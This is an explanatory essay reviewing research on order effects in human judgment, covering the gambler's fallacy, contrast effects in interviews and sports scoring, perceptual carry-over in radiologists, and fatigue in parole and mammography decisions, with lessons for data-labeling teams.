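In the model, the bias depends on how much weight the judge gives to her impression, which may be more than it deserves. In slides from 2015, Chen and colleagues note that greater confidence in the signal reduces the bias in decisions even if the judge still believes in the gambler's fallacy, and they don't require that confidence to be justified.

Suppose the annotator's true d is 1, but she thinks her impressions of good and bad items lie twice as far apart as they do. She doubles the weight of every impression, which halves the distance the bar moves. Her b1 is −0.079, about half of what it would be if she judged her skill correctly. Her accuracy rises only from 68.7% to 69.0%, and only because she gives less weight to a false prior. Anyone who used her b1 to estimate her skill would conclude that she was right about 79% of the time.

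So a low b1 is weak evidence that a judge is good, especially for experts, whose status may make them confident on items where their knowledge doesn't help. Conversely, a careful specialist who underrates her impressions will rely more on the prior and alternate more than her skill would suggest.

The loan officers may be a real example of this. Paying them for accuracy almost eliminated their tendency to alternate between approving and rejecting loans, but they became little or no better at telling good loans from bad. They may have trusted their reading of the files more without reading them any better. Other explanations also fit, such as that they tried harder to apply the same standard to every file.

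### When experts get the hardest items

Suppose a team labels medical answers. Generalists handle routine questions, on which their d is 1, and a specialist gets only the questions the generalists found too hard. The specialist's d would be 3 on routine questions, but it is 1 on the hard ones, so her b1 is −0.156, the same as the generalists'. A manager comparing the two queues would conclude that medical training does not reduce order effects.

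The manager would be wrong, because the generalists would do worse on the specialist's queue. If their d on those questions were 0.5, their b1 would be −0.33. Sending hard questions to the specialist is still the better policy, but it doesn't remove order effects from the labels. To learn whether expertise reduces the bias, the team would have to give both groups the same items.

The specialist's measured bias also depends on the mix of items the team sends her. If half were routine and half hard, her average b1 would be about −0.09. Changes in the mix could raise or lower her measured bias from month to month, even if her knowledge and beliefs stayed the same.

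### What the model leaves out

Assuming that judges never doubt their earlier decisions overstates experts' advantage. An annotator who knows that she is right only 69% of the time should not be sure that the last item she approved was good, so she has less reason to think that the urn is short of good items. If each annotator in the example allows for her own error rate, b1 becomes −0.060 for d = 1, −0.037 for d = 2 and −0.017 for d = 3. Precision still reduces the bias, but the bias at d = 1 is now less than four times the bias at d = 3, rather than eight times. Experts have better evidence about the current item, but they also have more reason to trust their last decision, and so to react to it. This could be one reason umpires alternated more after obvious pitches.

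The model also leaves out contrast effects, perceptual carry-over and fatigue. The first two change the impression itself, so trusting her impressions more does not protect a judge from them. Fatigue could lower d over a sitting, in which case the same annotator would alternate more in the afternoon than in the morning.

Finally, in the model, the size of the urn is fixed and expertise affects only the signal. In reality, expertise might also change the prior. Someone who has studied probability may imagine a much larger urn, or none. Researchers can test for this change in belief by asking people directly about random sequences.

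### Who holds the gambler's fallacy

In *Biased probability judgment*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) asked a representative sample of 1,012 people in Germany how likely a fair coin was to land tails after the sequence tails, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads. About 60% correctly answered 50%. Another 21% gave a higher number, as the gambler's fallacy predicts, while 9% gave a lower one and 10% said they didn't know.

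More educated people were much more likely to be right. So were people who could name many animals in 90 seconds, which Dohmen and colleagues used as a rough measure of acquired knowledge. Scores on a test of mental speed made no difference. This suggests that people learn that coin tosses are independent, rather than simply working it out by thinking quickly.

The closest thing to a test of domain experts is a survey of 153 Greek doctors in specialist training. In *Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents*, Msaouel, Kappos and colleagues (2014) put the problem in clinical terms. A health center sees about ten patients a month who are coughing up blood, and about one in ten such patients has tuberculosis. Nine have come this month, and none had it. The researchers asked the doctors how likely the next patient was to have tuberculosis.

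Only 54% of the doctors chose the right answer, which was a risk of about 10%. About 27% of all the doctors committed the gambler's fallacy by saying that the risk had gone up, and 19% said that the information didn't allow any conclusion. The 27% is close to the German 21%, but the questions and answer options differed too much to show that doctors do worse than the public. The survey does show that many doctors hold the false belief about patients, and not just about coins.

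Doctors who knew more statistics were more likely to avoid the fallacy. The survey included seven questions on the statistics found in medical papers, and the average doctor got two right. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 38% higher odds of getting the tuberculosis question right. Most of the doctors had taken a statistics course, but those who had didn't score better than those who hadn't. Doctors with a master's degree or a PhD felt considerably more familiar with statistics, yet they scored no better than their colleagues. A labeling team could therefore identify annotators without the false belief more reliably with a short test than from their CVs.

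Intelligence may not help either. Xue, He and colleagues (2012), in *The Gambler’s Fallacy Is Associated with Weak Affective Decision Making*, had 438 students at a leading Chinese university guess whether a computer would pick a red or a black card, and told them the picks were random. After a streak of four or more, the students bet against the streak 58% of the time, and those with higher scores on tests of intelligence and mental control did so slightly more often (a correlation of 0.17). This is weaker evidence of a false belief than it looks, because every guess had the same chance of winning and a student might have bet against streaks just to have a system.

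After streaks of one to three, the same students tended to bet that the computer would repeat its last pick. The simple urn model can't explain this, because it predicts a shift towards the other color after a single draw.

Teaching might reduce the bias more than credentials or intelligence do. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, gave people brief lessons on the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples reflect the population more reliably than small ones. The lessons made people use statistical reasoning more often and more skillfully. This is encouraging because the gambler's fallacy comes from expecting small samples to behave like large ones, but the evidence is indirect because the experiments didn't measure whether people's decisions alternated less.

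Researchers have recently disputed whether the gambler's fallacy is a belief about probability at all. Farmer, Warren and Hahn point out that researchers have largely inferred the belief from the sequences people produce when asked to make up random ones. Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025), in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, instead showed 750 online workers truly random sequences. According to *Replication Report* (van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues, 2026), they ran five experiments in which each participant saw 18 sequences of colored balls. Participants committed the fallacy when they had to name the next color, but did not reliably do so when they gave a probability for each color. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the fallacy arises when people choose, not when they estimate probabilities.

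*A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, however, reanalyzes the same data and finds the fallacy in people's stated probabilities too. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, had also found false beliefs about short random sequences in experiments that paid people according to their answers. The German survey may partly reconcile these findings. If only about a fifth of people hold the false belief, and some others expect streaks to continue, the average stated probability could still be close to correct.

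If Xiang and colleagues are right, the urn is the wrong model of how a judge thinks. Her prior would be accurate, and the tendency to alternate would enter only when she had to say yes or no. A precise impression of the case could still protect her by leaving less room for that tendency. But teaching her about probability might do little good, because she would already know that the last case has no bearing on the next.

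## Comparing each item with the one before it

A judge who understands chance perfectly can still mark an item down because the last one was better. The comparison can also have the opposite effect, called assimilation, where a better item raises the next one's rating. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments* (2004), Thomas Haar recalls that he and two friends took seven oral exams one after another as students and could choose who went in first. They never settled whether a brilliant first candidate would make the other two look better or worse.

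### What decides the direction

Haar later tested the question in experiments where participants first did a seemingly unrelated task that got them looking for either similarities or differences. Then, in the role of a teacher, they graded two students from written or recorded exams. The first student did either very well or very badly. Participants looking for similarities tended to grade the second student closer to the first, and those looking for differences tended to grade the two further apart. Over three experiments, the shift towards the first grade was larger than the shift away from it.

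The explanation came from the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler, who had argued in *'Everything is relative'* that a judge who suspects two things are alike looks for evidence that they are, while a judge who suspects they differ looks for differences. Suppose an annotator has just read an excellent answer. If the next one seems similar, she notices its clear structure and rates it higher. If it seems different, she notices its clumsy ending and rates it lower.

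The first answer may also change what an annotator means by a 5, even if she sees the second answer exactly as she would have seen it alone. Bless and Schwarz (2010) describe a family of theories in which earlier items shift the standard or the ends of the scale. Contrast is the normal result in these theories, whereas assimilation is the default in Mussweiler's. The standard can shift less when the scale has a fixed meaning, such as a set deduction for each fault.

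Studies of essay marking have found both contrast, where scores move away from the previous essay's, and assimilation, where they move toward it. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* reports that students in early experiments gave mediocre essays higher scores after poor essays than after good ones. Most of these experiments used raters with little experience and no training. Studies of large-scale examinations have instead found assimilation. Training may not explain the difference, because the early experiments also placed mediocre essays after deliberately good or bad ones. Large gaps in quality encourage contrast, and neighboring essays in a real exam are usually closer in quality.

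### Interviews for grants and consulting jobs

The best field evidence on contrast comes from *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024), which covers 29,466 interviews for a German grant program for university students and 8,423 interviews at a large consulting company. In the grant program, each evaluator interviewed about twelve candidates over two days and rated them from 1 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a vote to admit. At the consulting company, each consultant usually interviewed three job applicants in a day.

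The order of candidates was close to random in both processes, and evaluators had no quota to fill. Three people assessed each candidate independently, so when Radbruch and Schiprowski studied one person's assessment, they could measure the candidate's quality by the average of the other two. This measure is noisy, but the other two assessors had seen different candidates beforehand, so they did not share the first assessor's order effect.

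When the previous candidate's measured quality was one standard deviation higher, the current candidate's rating fell by 0.09 standard deviations in the grant program and 0.12 at the consulting company. The same increase in the current candidate's own quality raised the rating by 0.35 and 0.23, respectively. The previous candidate's quality therefore affected the rating about a quarter as much as the current candidate's own quality in the grant program, and about half as much at the consulting company. Other candidates in the grant sequence also affected the rating, even those who came later, because evaluators could revise their ratings at the end. But the previous candidate's effect was about three times as large as the average other candidate's.

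In the regression on votes, b1 was −0.057 for the grant program and −0.131 for the consulting company. Radbruch and Schiprowski also express these as falls of about 15% and 40% relative to the yes-vote rates of 37% and 31%. The 40% in their abstract is therefore a drop of 13 percentage points. By the reversal-rate formula, order reversed about 2.7% of grant votes and 5.6% of consulting votes.

Having several assessors did not remove the problem. Each candidate had two interviews that could come right after another candidate's, and a yes vote for the previous candidate in one of them reduced the later candidate's chance of getting the grant or job by about a fifth. In an earlier version of the paper, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2021) estimated that 15% of grant candidates would have received a different rating if evaluators had judged everyone against the same objective standard.

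These data favor contrast over the gambler's fallacy more clearly than the asylum data could. Two yes votes in a row lowered the next candidate's chances no more than their separate effects combined. At the consulting company, a predecessor with strong cognitive skills lowered the next candidate's cognitive score by 0.096, compared with 0.035 for a predecessor with strong social skills. A general feeling that a weak candidate is due would not explain that gap. The matching gap for social skills was smaller and could have been due to chance.

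### A benchmark made of memories

Radbruch and Schiprowski explain the results with a model in which the evaluator compares each candidate with a benchmark:

valuation = q + σ × (q − n)

Here q is the candidate's quality as the evaluator perceives it, and n is the benchmark, a weighted average of the earlier candidates whom the evaluator remembers. The factor σ measures how much attention the difference between them attracts, which grows with the size of the difference. In an invented example where σ is 0.3, a candidate with q = 6 scores 5.4 against a benchmark of 8 and 6.6 against a benchmark of 4.

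The benchmark is a weighted average of remembered candidates, in which recent candidates and those who resemble the current one count for more. The weights add up to one, so each additional remembered candidate reduces the others' share. If each interview counts half as much as the one after it, the previous candidate makes up the whole benchmark in the second interview, 67% of it in the third and about 50% by the twelfth. If memories fade more slowly, the previous candidate's share falls further.

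The votes followed this pattern:

- In the grant program, a yes vote lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes by about 10 percentage points in the second and third interviews, but by only 3 points in the last three. At the consulting company, the drop went from about 15 points in the second interview to 9 in the third.
- A gap of an hour or more roughly halved the effect in the grant program, and a night's break brought it close to zero.
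- The effect was about 8 points when the previous candidate shared more characteristics (such as gender and field of study) with the current candidate than the one before that did. It was about 2 points when the previous candidate shared fewer.

Radbruch and Schiprowski also separated the effect of time passing from the effect of seeing new candidates. They compared previous candidates whom the evaluator had seen equally long ago, between 45 and 90 minutes earlier. Those with no interview in between had much more influence than those with one in between. Forgetting seems to come largely from newer memories interfering with older ones.

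The result for similar candidates is awkward for Mussweiler's theory, which links perceived similarity to assimilation. One way to reconcile them is that a shared background determines whom the evaluator remembers, while the gap in quality determines what the comparison does. Contrast came mainly from neighboring candidates who differed a lot in quality. In an appendix, Radbruch and Schiprowski also consider a version of the model that allows both effects:

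valuation = n + σ × (q − n)

When the gap is small, σ is close to zero and the valuation stays near the benchmark (assimilation). When the gap is large, σ grows and contrast dominates. This version fitted the interview data slightly less well. Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest that interviewers notice even small differences because their job is to tell candidates apart.

### Experience and training made no detectable difference

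The contrast effect faded within a sequence of interviews but returned in the next sequence. The effect was about as large for grant evaluators at their first workshop as for those who had done three or more, and about as large for consultants on their first interview day as for those who had already done twelve or more. For three other comparisons, the table shows the percentage-point change in the chance of a yes vote after a previous yes.

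| Process | Evaluators compared | Effect in the first group | Effect in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant program | Without or with a two-day interviewer training | −5.8 | −5.5 |
| Grant program | Younger or older than the median | −6.6 | −4.8 |
| Consulting company | Without or with managerial responsibility | −9.7 | −14.4 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that training is useless. The data are compatible with anything from a cut of about half to a moderate increase.

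The range of experience was also narrow. A grant evaluator with three earlier workshops had done about 36 interviews, spread over several years. Asylum judges had much more experience, which may well be why experience reduced alternation among them but not here. Radbruch and Schiprowski also summarize a speed-dating experiment by Bhargava and Fisman, with 474 participants. Men were less interested in a partner after meeting a more attractive one, but the effect was close to zero among people who went speed dating every week. The effect was no smaller among people who went every two weeks than among those who went less often. Practice may help only when it is frequent, though weekly speed daters probably differ from other people in other ways too.

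### Four ways to redesign the interviews

From January to March 2023, the grant program briefed evaluators on the contrast effect, summarized the findings and suggested ways to counteract it. Radbruch and Schiprowski found no significant change in the effect, and their estimates rule out a reduction of half or more.

They examined the other options only on paper. In a simulation, arranging the grant interviews so that similar candidates rarely followed one another reduced the average effect by about 40%, or 20% if the organizers judged similarity by gender alone. Each added assessor helped only a little, and halving the influence of previous candidates on the final decision would take about ten interviews per candidate instead of three. The proposal that needs the fewest resources is to flag decisions that depend on an interview held right after an unusually strong or weak candidate, so that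 the committee can discuss them or ask for another assessment.

### MBA interviewers and research panels

Another large set of interviews points to a different cause. Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, analyzed 9,323 interviews that 31 interviewers conducted for an American business school. The interviewers saw about four or five applicants a day and scored each from 1 to 5. When the average score of the day's earlier applicants was 0.75 points (one standard deviation) higher, the next applicant's score was about 0.075 points lower. To offset this, the applicant would have needed 30 more points on the GMAT, the standard admission test, or 23 more months of work experience. Simonsohn and Gino could estimate the effect separately for 18 interviewers, and it was negative for 17 of them.

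They attribute it to "narrow bracketing", in which interviewers try to make each day's scores look like their usual distribution. Scores for specific qualities such as communication skills showed no clear effect, although direct comparison should affect those most. Earlier scores also had more influence later in the day, as one would expect if interviewers were balancing each day's scores.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why the growth looks like the opposite of what happened in the grant program. Simonsohn and Gino tracked the average of all the day's earlier scores, while Radbruch and Schiprowski tracked only the previous candidate. If every earlier applicant has the same small influence, the coefficient on the day's average grows with the number of applicants, so both processes could be at work. The results for specific qualities do conflict, because contrast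 appeared in those scores at the consulting company but not at the business school.

The data warrant caution because other researchers have alleged data manipulation in several of Gino's other papers. Simonsohn checked the original files and saw no sign of tampering, he reported on Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where Gino's co-authors documented their data. But he could not confirm the records with the admissions office, which no longer had them.

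Expert panels can also be influenced by the previous item. *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2021) found that a panel was less likely to fund a research and development project right after funding another. The analysis covers 763 decisions by a single panel, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *5 reasons innovative R&D projects don't get funded*, which describes such panels as made up of senior managers and leading engineers. The effect was stronger later in the meeting, which is easier to explain by the panel keeping count of how much it had approved than by a fading contrast with the last project. If money was tight, some of that caution may have been reasonable.

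### Gymnasts, divers and musicians

Sports judges have formal training, written criteria and long experience, but studies of them disagree about the direction of the bias. Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison*, found assimilation in gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics, where a good performance raised the next gymnast's score. Their follow-up experiments produced assimilation when two athletes appeared to come from the same country and contrast when they appeared to come from different ones. Rotthoff's later study of the 2009 world championships found no influence from the previous gymnast.

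Kramer (2017) reports a contrast effect in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*. He analyzed 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 Olympics, where eleven judges scored each dive and eight pairs of divers took turns in each round. Across all rounds, neighboring scores were positively correlated, but only because later rounds had harder dives and so lower scores. Within rounds, the correlation was between −0.19 and −0.36 in six of the eight events and about zero in the other two. Kramer suggests that the judges look for differences because their task is to spot where two divers diverge.

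The evidence is much weaker than one would expect from the number of scores. If a judge gives eight scores in random order, the correlation between neighbors will average about −0.14 without any bias, for the same reason that separate intercepts push b1 down in short sequences. The average over Kramer's eight events is close to that, at −0.21. The divers also kept the same order in every round, so each event provides only one random order. If a strong pair happened to follow a weak one, it did so in all five or six rounds, and all eleven judges would seem to show contrast even if every score was fair.

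Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) point out in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* that gymnastics coaches order their team by talent and send the best gymnast last. Neighboring gymnasts may therefore get similar scores because they are similarly good, rather than because of sequential bias.

Coaches do this because judges avoid extreme scores at the start, while they are still working out how to use the scale. This puts the best early performers at a disadvantage. Unkelbach and Memmert cite the same pattern in figure skating and the Eurovision Song Contest. Ginsburgh and van Ours found that a pianist's place in the running order of a classical piano competition affected the assessment. But Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Start order and medal outcomes*, found that starting position made little overall difference to medals in men's gymnastics finals.

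### Wine tasters who know more

In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues had 142 people in Ontario taste two to five samples of wine and name their favorite. Each person's samples were all the same wine. Both more and less knowledgeable tasters favored the first sample, but among people who tasted four or five, only the more knowledgeable also favored the last.

Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that tasters keep a current favorite in mind and compare each new wine with it. If the new wine wins each comparison 30% of the time, the first of two wines ends up as the favorite 70% of the time. With five wines, the first has to win four comparisons, so its chance is 0.7⁴ = 24%. The last has to win only one, so its chance is 30%, while the three in the middle have chances of 10%, 15% and 21%. On this account, knowledgeable tasters kept comparing to the end, while the others found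 it too demanding and stuck with an early favorite.

Unlike most of the field evidence, this experiment compares people with different levels of domain knowledge, but it is small. Only 21 knowledgeable people tasted five wines, and the researchers tested whether each group's choices were evenly spread, not whether the two groups differed. The knowledgeable tasters were students and local residents who scored well on a questionnaire, not professionals. Most importantly, the wines were identical, so being able to tell wines apart could not help anyone. Knowledgeable tasters might have been less affected by order if one wine had been better.

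People at real tastings also tend to prefer the last drink. Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues (2018), in *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky when tasting options*, examined 136 tastings of seven whiskies each and found that the last one got the highest ratings, even after they controlled for its age and alcohol content. Professional judges can have the opposite preference. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that judges on *The Great British Bake Off*, a television baking contest, favored the first dish in blind tastings.

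### More memories or a firmer standard

One argument is that experts should be more sensitive to order because they remember more cases to compare each new item with. The opposing argument is that the previous item should matter less to experts because they have a firmer idea of what good work looks like.

The argument from memory does not distinguish how many cases a judge remembers from how often she compares them. In the benchmark model, remembering more cases weakens the influence of the last one, because it makes up a smaller share of the benchmark. An expert who remembered hundreds of old cases would have a benchmark that hardly moved, which amounts to a firm standard. Comparing more often could make experts more sensitive to the last case, and the wine experiment supports only that version of the argument.

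But experienced interviewers don't seem to draw on the candidates they interviewed in the past. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that the previous candidate clearly affected an evaluator's current vote, while the average quality of the candidates the evaluator had seen in the past year had no detectable effect. Evaluators seem to set a new benchmark at each session, mostly from the people they have just met. This is evidence against both arguments, at least for people who interview only occasionally.

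The best support for a firmer standard is still the fall in alternation among asylum judges, but this evidence is indirect because more precise impressions of each case could produce the same fall. Research on gymnastics judges is ambiguous in the same way. *Judging the Judges* (2018) describes findings that novices look down at their scoring sheets more often than experienced international judges and so miss mistakes. Catching more mistakes makes a judge more accurate, but it doesn't determine how many points to deduct for each one.

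Subject expertise probably protects people who are new to rating from sequential bias on some judgments but not others. A cardiologist can recognize a dangerous dose in a chatbot's answer whatever she read before it. But her medical training gives her no fixed line between a 3 and a 4 for clarity, so her first few clarity ratings are likely to depend heavily on which answers she sees first.

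## Perceptual carry-over and fatigue in long sessions

A judge with a firm standard can still misjudge an item by misperceiving it. Serial dependence biases what a person sees now toward what they saw in the last few seconds, even if they don't compare items or hold a false belief about streaks.

### Why vision borrows from the recent past

Serial dependence is usually helpful because most objects stay where they are while blinks, shadows and eye movements keep interrupting a person's view. *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response* (2024) gives the example of someone briefly dazzled by glare from a passing windshield, who can safely assume that the trees in front of them are still there.

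A simple formula shows when it pays to use the past. Suppose a person has a noisy view of an object now and remembers a noisy view from a few seconds ago. Call the variance of the error s² in the current view and p² in the earlier one, and let c² be the variance of any change in the object between the two. The most accurate estimate blends both views and gives the earlier one a weight of

w = s² / (s² + p² + c²)

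If the object hasn't changed and both views are equally noisy, w is 1/2, and the best estimate is the average of the two. But radiographs of two different patients are unrelated, so c² is large and w should be close to zero. Serial dependence becomes a bias when the visual system blends such images anyway.

Serial dependence is strongest between similar objects that appear close together in space and time, as Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*. The formula also predicts weaker serial dependence when the current view is clear, because s² is then small. *Serial dependence predicts generalization in perceptual learning* (2026) reports this pattern. People's judgments of a target's orientation shifted 15% of the way towards the previous target, most strongly when the current target was hard to see and the previous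 one had been clear. If training lets a radiologist see a lesion more clearly than a layperson does, it should therefore reduce serial dependence.

### Radiologists and simulated lesions

Manassi and colleagues recruited 15 radiologists at a conference, 13 of whom finished the experiment. On each of 255 trials, a blurry gray shape representing a lesion appeared for half a second on top of a real mammogram. The radiologist then adjusted a second shape until it seemed to match the first. All the shapes came from a loop of 147, each slightly different from its neighbors, so the researchers could measure the size and direction of every error.

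The radiologists' answers shifted about 13% of the way towards the previous shape. If that shape was ten steps along the loop from the current one, the answer was off by about 1.3 steps towards it. Twelve of the 13 radiologists showed this bias. The last two shapes both affected answers, including shapes seen as far back as ten seconds. Shapes that had not yet appeared had no effect, so the bias is unlikely to be a statistical artifact.

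Manassi and colleagues also divided the loop into three categories. A third of category mistakes would match the previous shape's category by chance, but the actual share was 8 percentage points higher. They describe this as 8% more misclassifications than noise would produce, but the figure measures the direction of the mistakes rather than their number.

Eleven students with no medical training did the same task, and their answers shifted by about 14%. The difference between the groups was far from significant. But with so few people, the true shift among radiologists could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds smaller than the students' to 50% larger.

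The choice of shapes limits the comparison even more than the sample size does. Knowing what a tumor looks like doesn't help anyone match a gray blob, and the radiologists were no more accurate than the students (the average error was about nine steps in both groups). The formula predicts an equal pull when two groups see equally well. The experiment therefore suggests that years of reading radiographs don't eliminate serial dependence in general, but it can't show whether knowledge reduces the pull on real lesions, where radiologists do see more than students.

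When two successive shapes appeared on roughly opposite sides of the screen, the radiologists showed no significant pull, but the students still did. This hints at a difference, although the two groups did not differ significantly from each other at any distance.

In a hospital, the effect might reverse. Radiologists take about two seconds, rather than half a second, to fix their eyes on the first mass in a radiograph. In experiments with longer viewing, an image looked denser after fatty tissue and less dense after dense tissue, so perception shifted away from the previous image.

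The follow-up used more realistic images but no radiologists. In *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram*, Ren, Canas-Bajo and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on real mammograms and used it to produce 20 loops of artificial ones. Earlier work had found that many clinicians couldn't tell such images from real mammograms at the same low resolution. Eighty people without medical expertise did the matching task online. Category errors towards the previous image exceeded errors away from it by about 7 percentage points, and the pull again lasted for two images.

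Ren and colleagues say their results don't establish serial dependence in clinical practice. They also cite a study of face recognition as evidence that serial dependence can increase with expertise, the opposite of what the formula would lead us to expect.

Researchers still dispute whether earlier stimuli change what people see or what they decide. *Serial dependence improves performance and biases confidence-based decisions* (Maldonado Moscoso, Burr and Cicchini, 2023) explains that carry-over in vision should improve perception, while carry-over at the decision stage would only add bias. In *Response boosts serial dependence in the numerosity estimation task* (2024), people estimated how many items a display contained. The previous display pulled their estimates if they had responded to it, but had no significant effect if they had only looked at it. However, Manassi and colleagues cite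 several experiments that found carry-over without a previous response.

The answer matters for people who label text. Seeing a blurred shape has little in common with reading a paragraph about tax law, but a bias towards one's last decision could affect any judgment.

### Parole judges and their lunch breaks

Serial dependence fades within seconds, whereas session drift can build over hours. The best-known evidence of drift comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analyzed 1,112 Israeli parole board rulings by eight judges with an average of more than 22 years' experience. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a break.

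Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then choose the easiest option, which is to leave the prisoner's situation as it is. Favorable rulings did take longer than unfavorable ones (7.4 minutes on average versus 5.2). The decline in favorable rulings remained after controls for the severity of the crime, time served, previous prison terms and access to a rehabilitation program.

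The conclusion depends on strong and weak cases being spread evenly across each session. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because the order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and because judges chose their breaks without knowing the details of the next case. But lawyers, a parole judge, and prison and court staff told Weinshall-Margel and Shapard that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners who had a lawyer.

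Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Legal representation also can't explain the whole decline, because even if every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, whereas the observed rate fell from 65% to zero.

Glöckner (2016) argues in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that sensible time management could explain much of the rest. He simulated a judge who never tires or makes mistakes, but who won't start a case that would run past the end of the session. Because favorable rulings take longer, they are less likely to fit into the last few minutes. In one version, with five minutes left, 46% of the cases heading for rejection would still fit, but only 12% of those heading for approval. If 36% of all cases deserve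 approval, approvals would make up only 13% of the cases the judge could finish. The longer cases move to the start of the next session and raise the approval rate there.

The time-management explanation assumes that the judge can guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. When Glöckner removed that assumption, the drop shrank to about 15 percentage points, and it appeared only because he had copied the original study's practice of discarding the last 5% of cases in each session. Time management also doesn't explain why success rates were so high first thing in the morning. Glöckner concludes that time management accounts for part of the decline and that any effect of tiredness is probably small. In a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, mental depletion had almost no effect on performance.

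All eight judges were veterans, so the data can't show whether newer judges would have drifted more. If some of the decline is real, two decades of experience did not prevent it.

### A trial with 1.2 million women

Breast screening in England allowed a much better test, because researchers could control the order of cases and find out which women had cancer. Two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms, working in batches of a few dozen women. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as "highly skilled, pressurised, repetitive and frequently intellectually unchallenging".

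People doing long detection tasks often show a *vigilance decrement*, detecting less as time goes on. Radar operators in the Second World War began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. If mammogram readers tire in the same way, two who read a batch in the same order will both be most likely to miss cancers in the same women. The pair should then catch more cancers if one of them reads the batch in reverse order.

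*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether two readers detect more cancer when they work through a batch in opposite orders. The trial covered 46 screening centers, 360 readers and 1,194,147 women, and a computer randomly assigned each of 37,688 batches to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same one. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 0.05 points, or one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the interval rules out a gain that large.

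Reading in opposite orders also made no significant difference to how often the two readers disagreed or how many women they recalled for further tests. At most centers, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect. But the result was the same at the 16 centers that prevented this.

Reversing the order didn't help because readers were about as likely to detect cancer in the 40th woman of a batch as in the first. But their recall rate fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the 40th case.

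The researchers later studied longer sessions, in which readers worked through several batches without a break. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted how many women a reader had assessed since last pausing for at least 20 minutes. To estimate how many cancers the readers had missed, they also included those found within three years of screening.

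| Women assessed since the last break | Recall rate | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.7% | 74 seconds |
| 100 | 3.7% | 61 seconds |
| 200 | 3.2% | 55 seconds |

The share of cancers that readers detected did not change significantly as they worked through 200 women's cases, which takes most readers more than two hours. They became faster and raised fewer false alarms. Differences between the women don't explain the drop in false alarms, because it appeared whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards.

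The readers' signal precision stayed about the same, but as the session went on, they required more evidence before recalling a woman. They missed few or no additional cancers as a result, probably because readers start with a very low threshold and recall women with minimal signs. Breaks partly reset the threshold. The recall rate began at about 5% after a night's rest but was slightly lower after shorter breaks.

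In some settings, readers who set a higher bar for flagging a case can miss more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women in which cancer detections fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000. The study could not rule out that readers had put off difficult cases until later.

Mammogram readers, like the parole judges, drifted towards saying no, but the drift was much smaller and made them more accurate. Their working conditions may have helped, because a reader can look at a mammogram for as long as necessary and decide when to rest, whereas the signal in many laboratory tests of vigilance appears only briefly. Expertise may have helped too. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention a study in which experienced CCTV operators were less prone to lapses while watching a test film. The trial can't separate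 these explanations, because every reader was qualified and had to assess at least 5,000 women a year.

It also wasn't designed to detect serial dependence or contrast effects. Reversing a batch changes which mammogram comes immediately before a given woman's, but every reader still sees mammograms one after another.

Experts make more mistakes at the end of very long days. *Fatigue in radiology* (2019) describes a study of ten radiology trainees who worked shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their initial reports and the final ones occurred in 2% of cases during the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies late in shifts. Shorter sessions, such as two hours of self-paced work, may still be safe for experts.

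### When the thing to find is rare

A judge's standard can also drift because the mix of items changes. In the *low-prevalence effect*, people looking for something rare become reluctant to report it, so they miss it more often. In *prevalence-induced concept change*, people instead broaden their definition of the thing as it becomes rarer.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, summarize the experiments by Levari and colleagues (2018) that introduced concept change. Participants saw dots ranging from blue to purple and judged whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer, participants started calling some purple dots blue. Similarly, they judged more neutral faces to be threatening when threatening faces became rare, and more ambiguous research proposals to be unethical when clearly unethical ones became rare.

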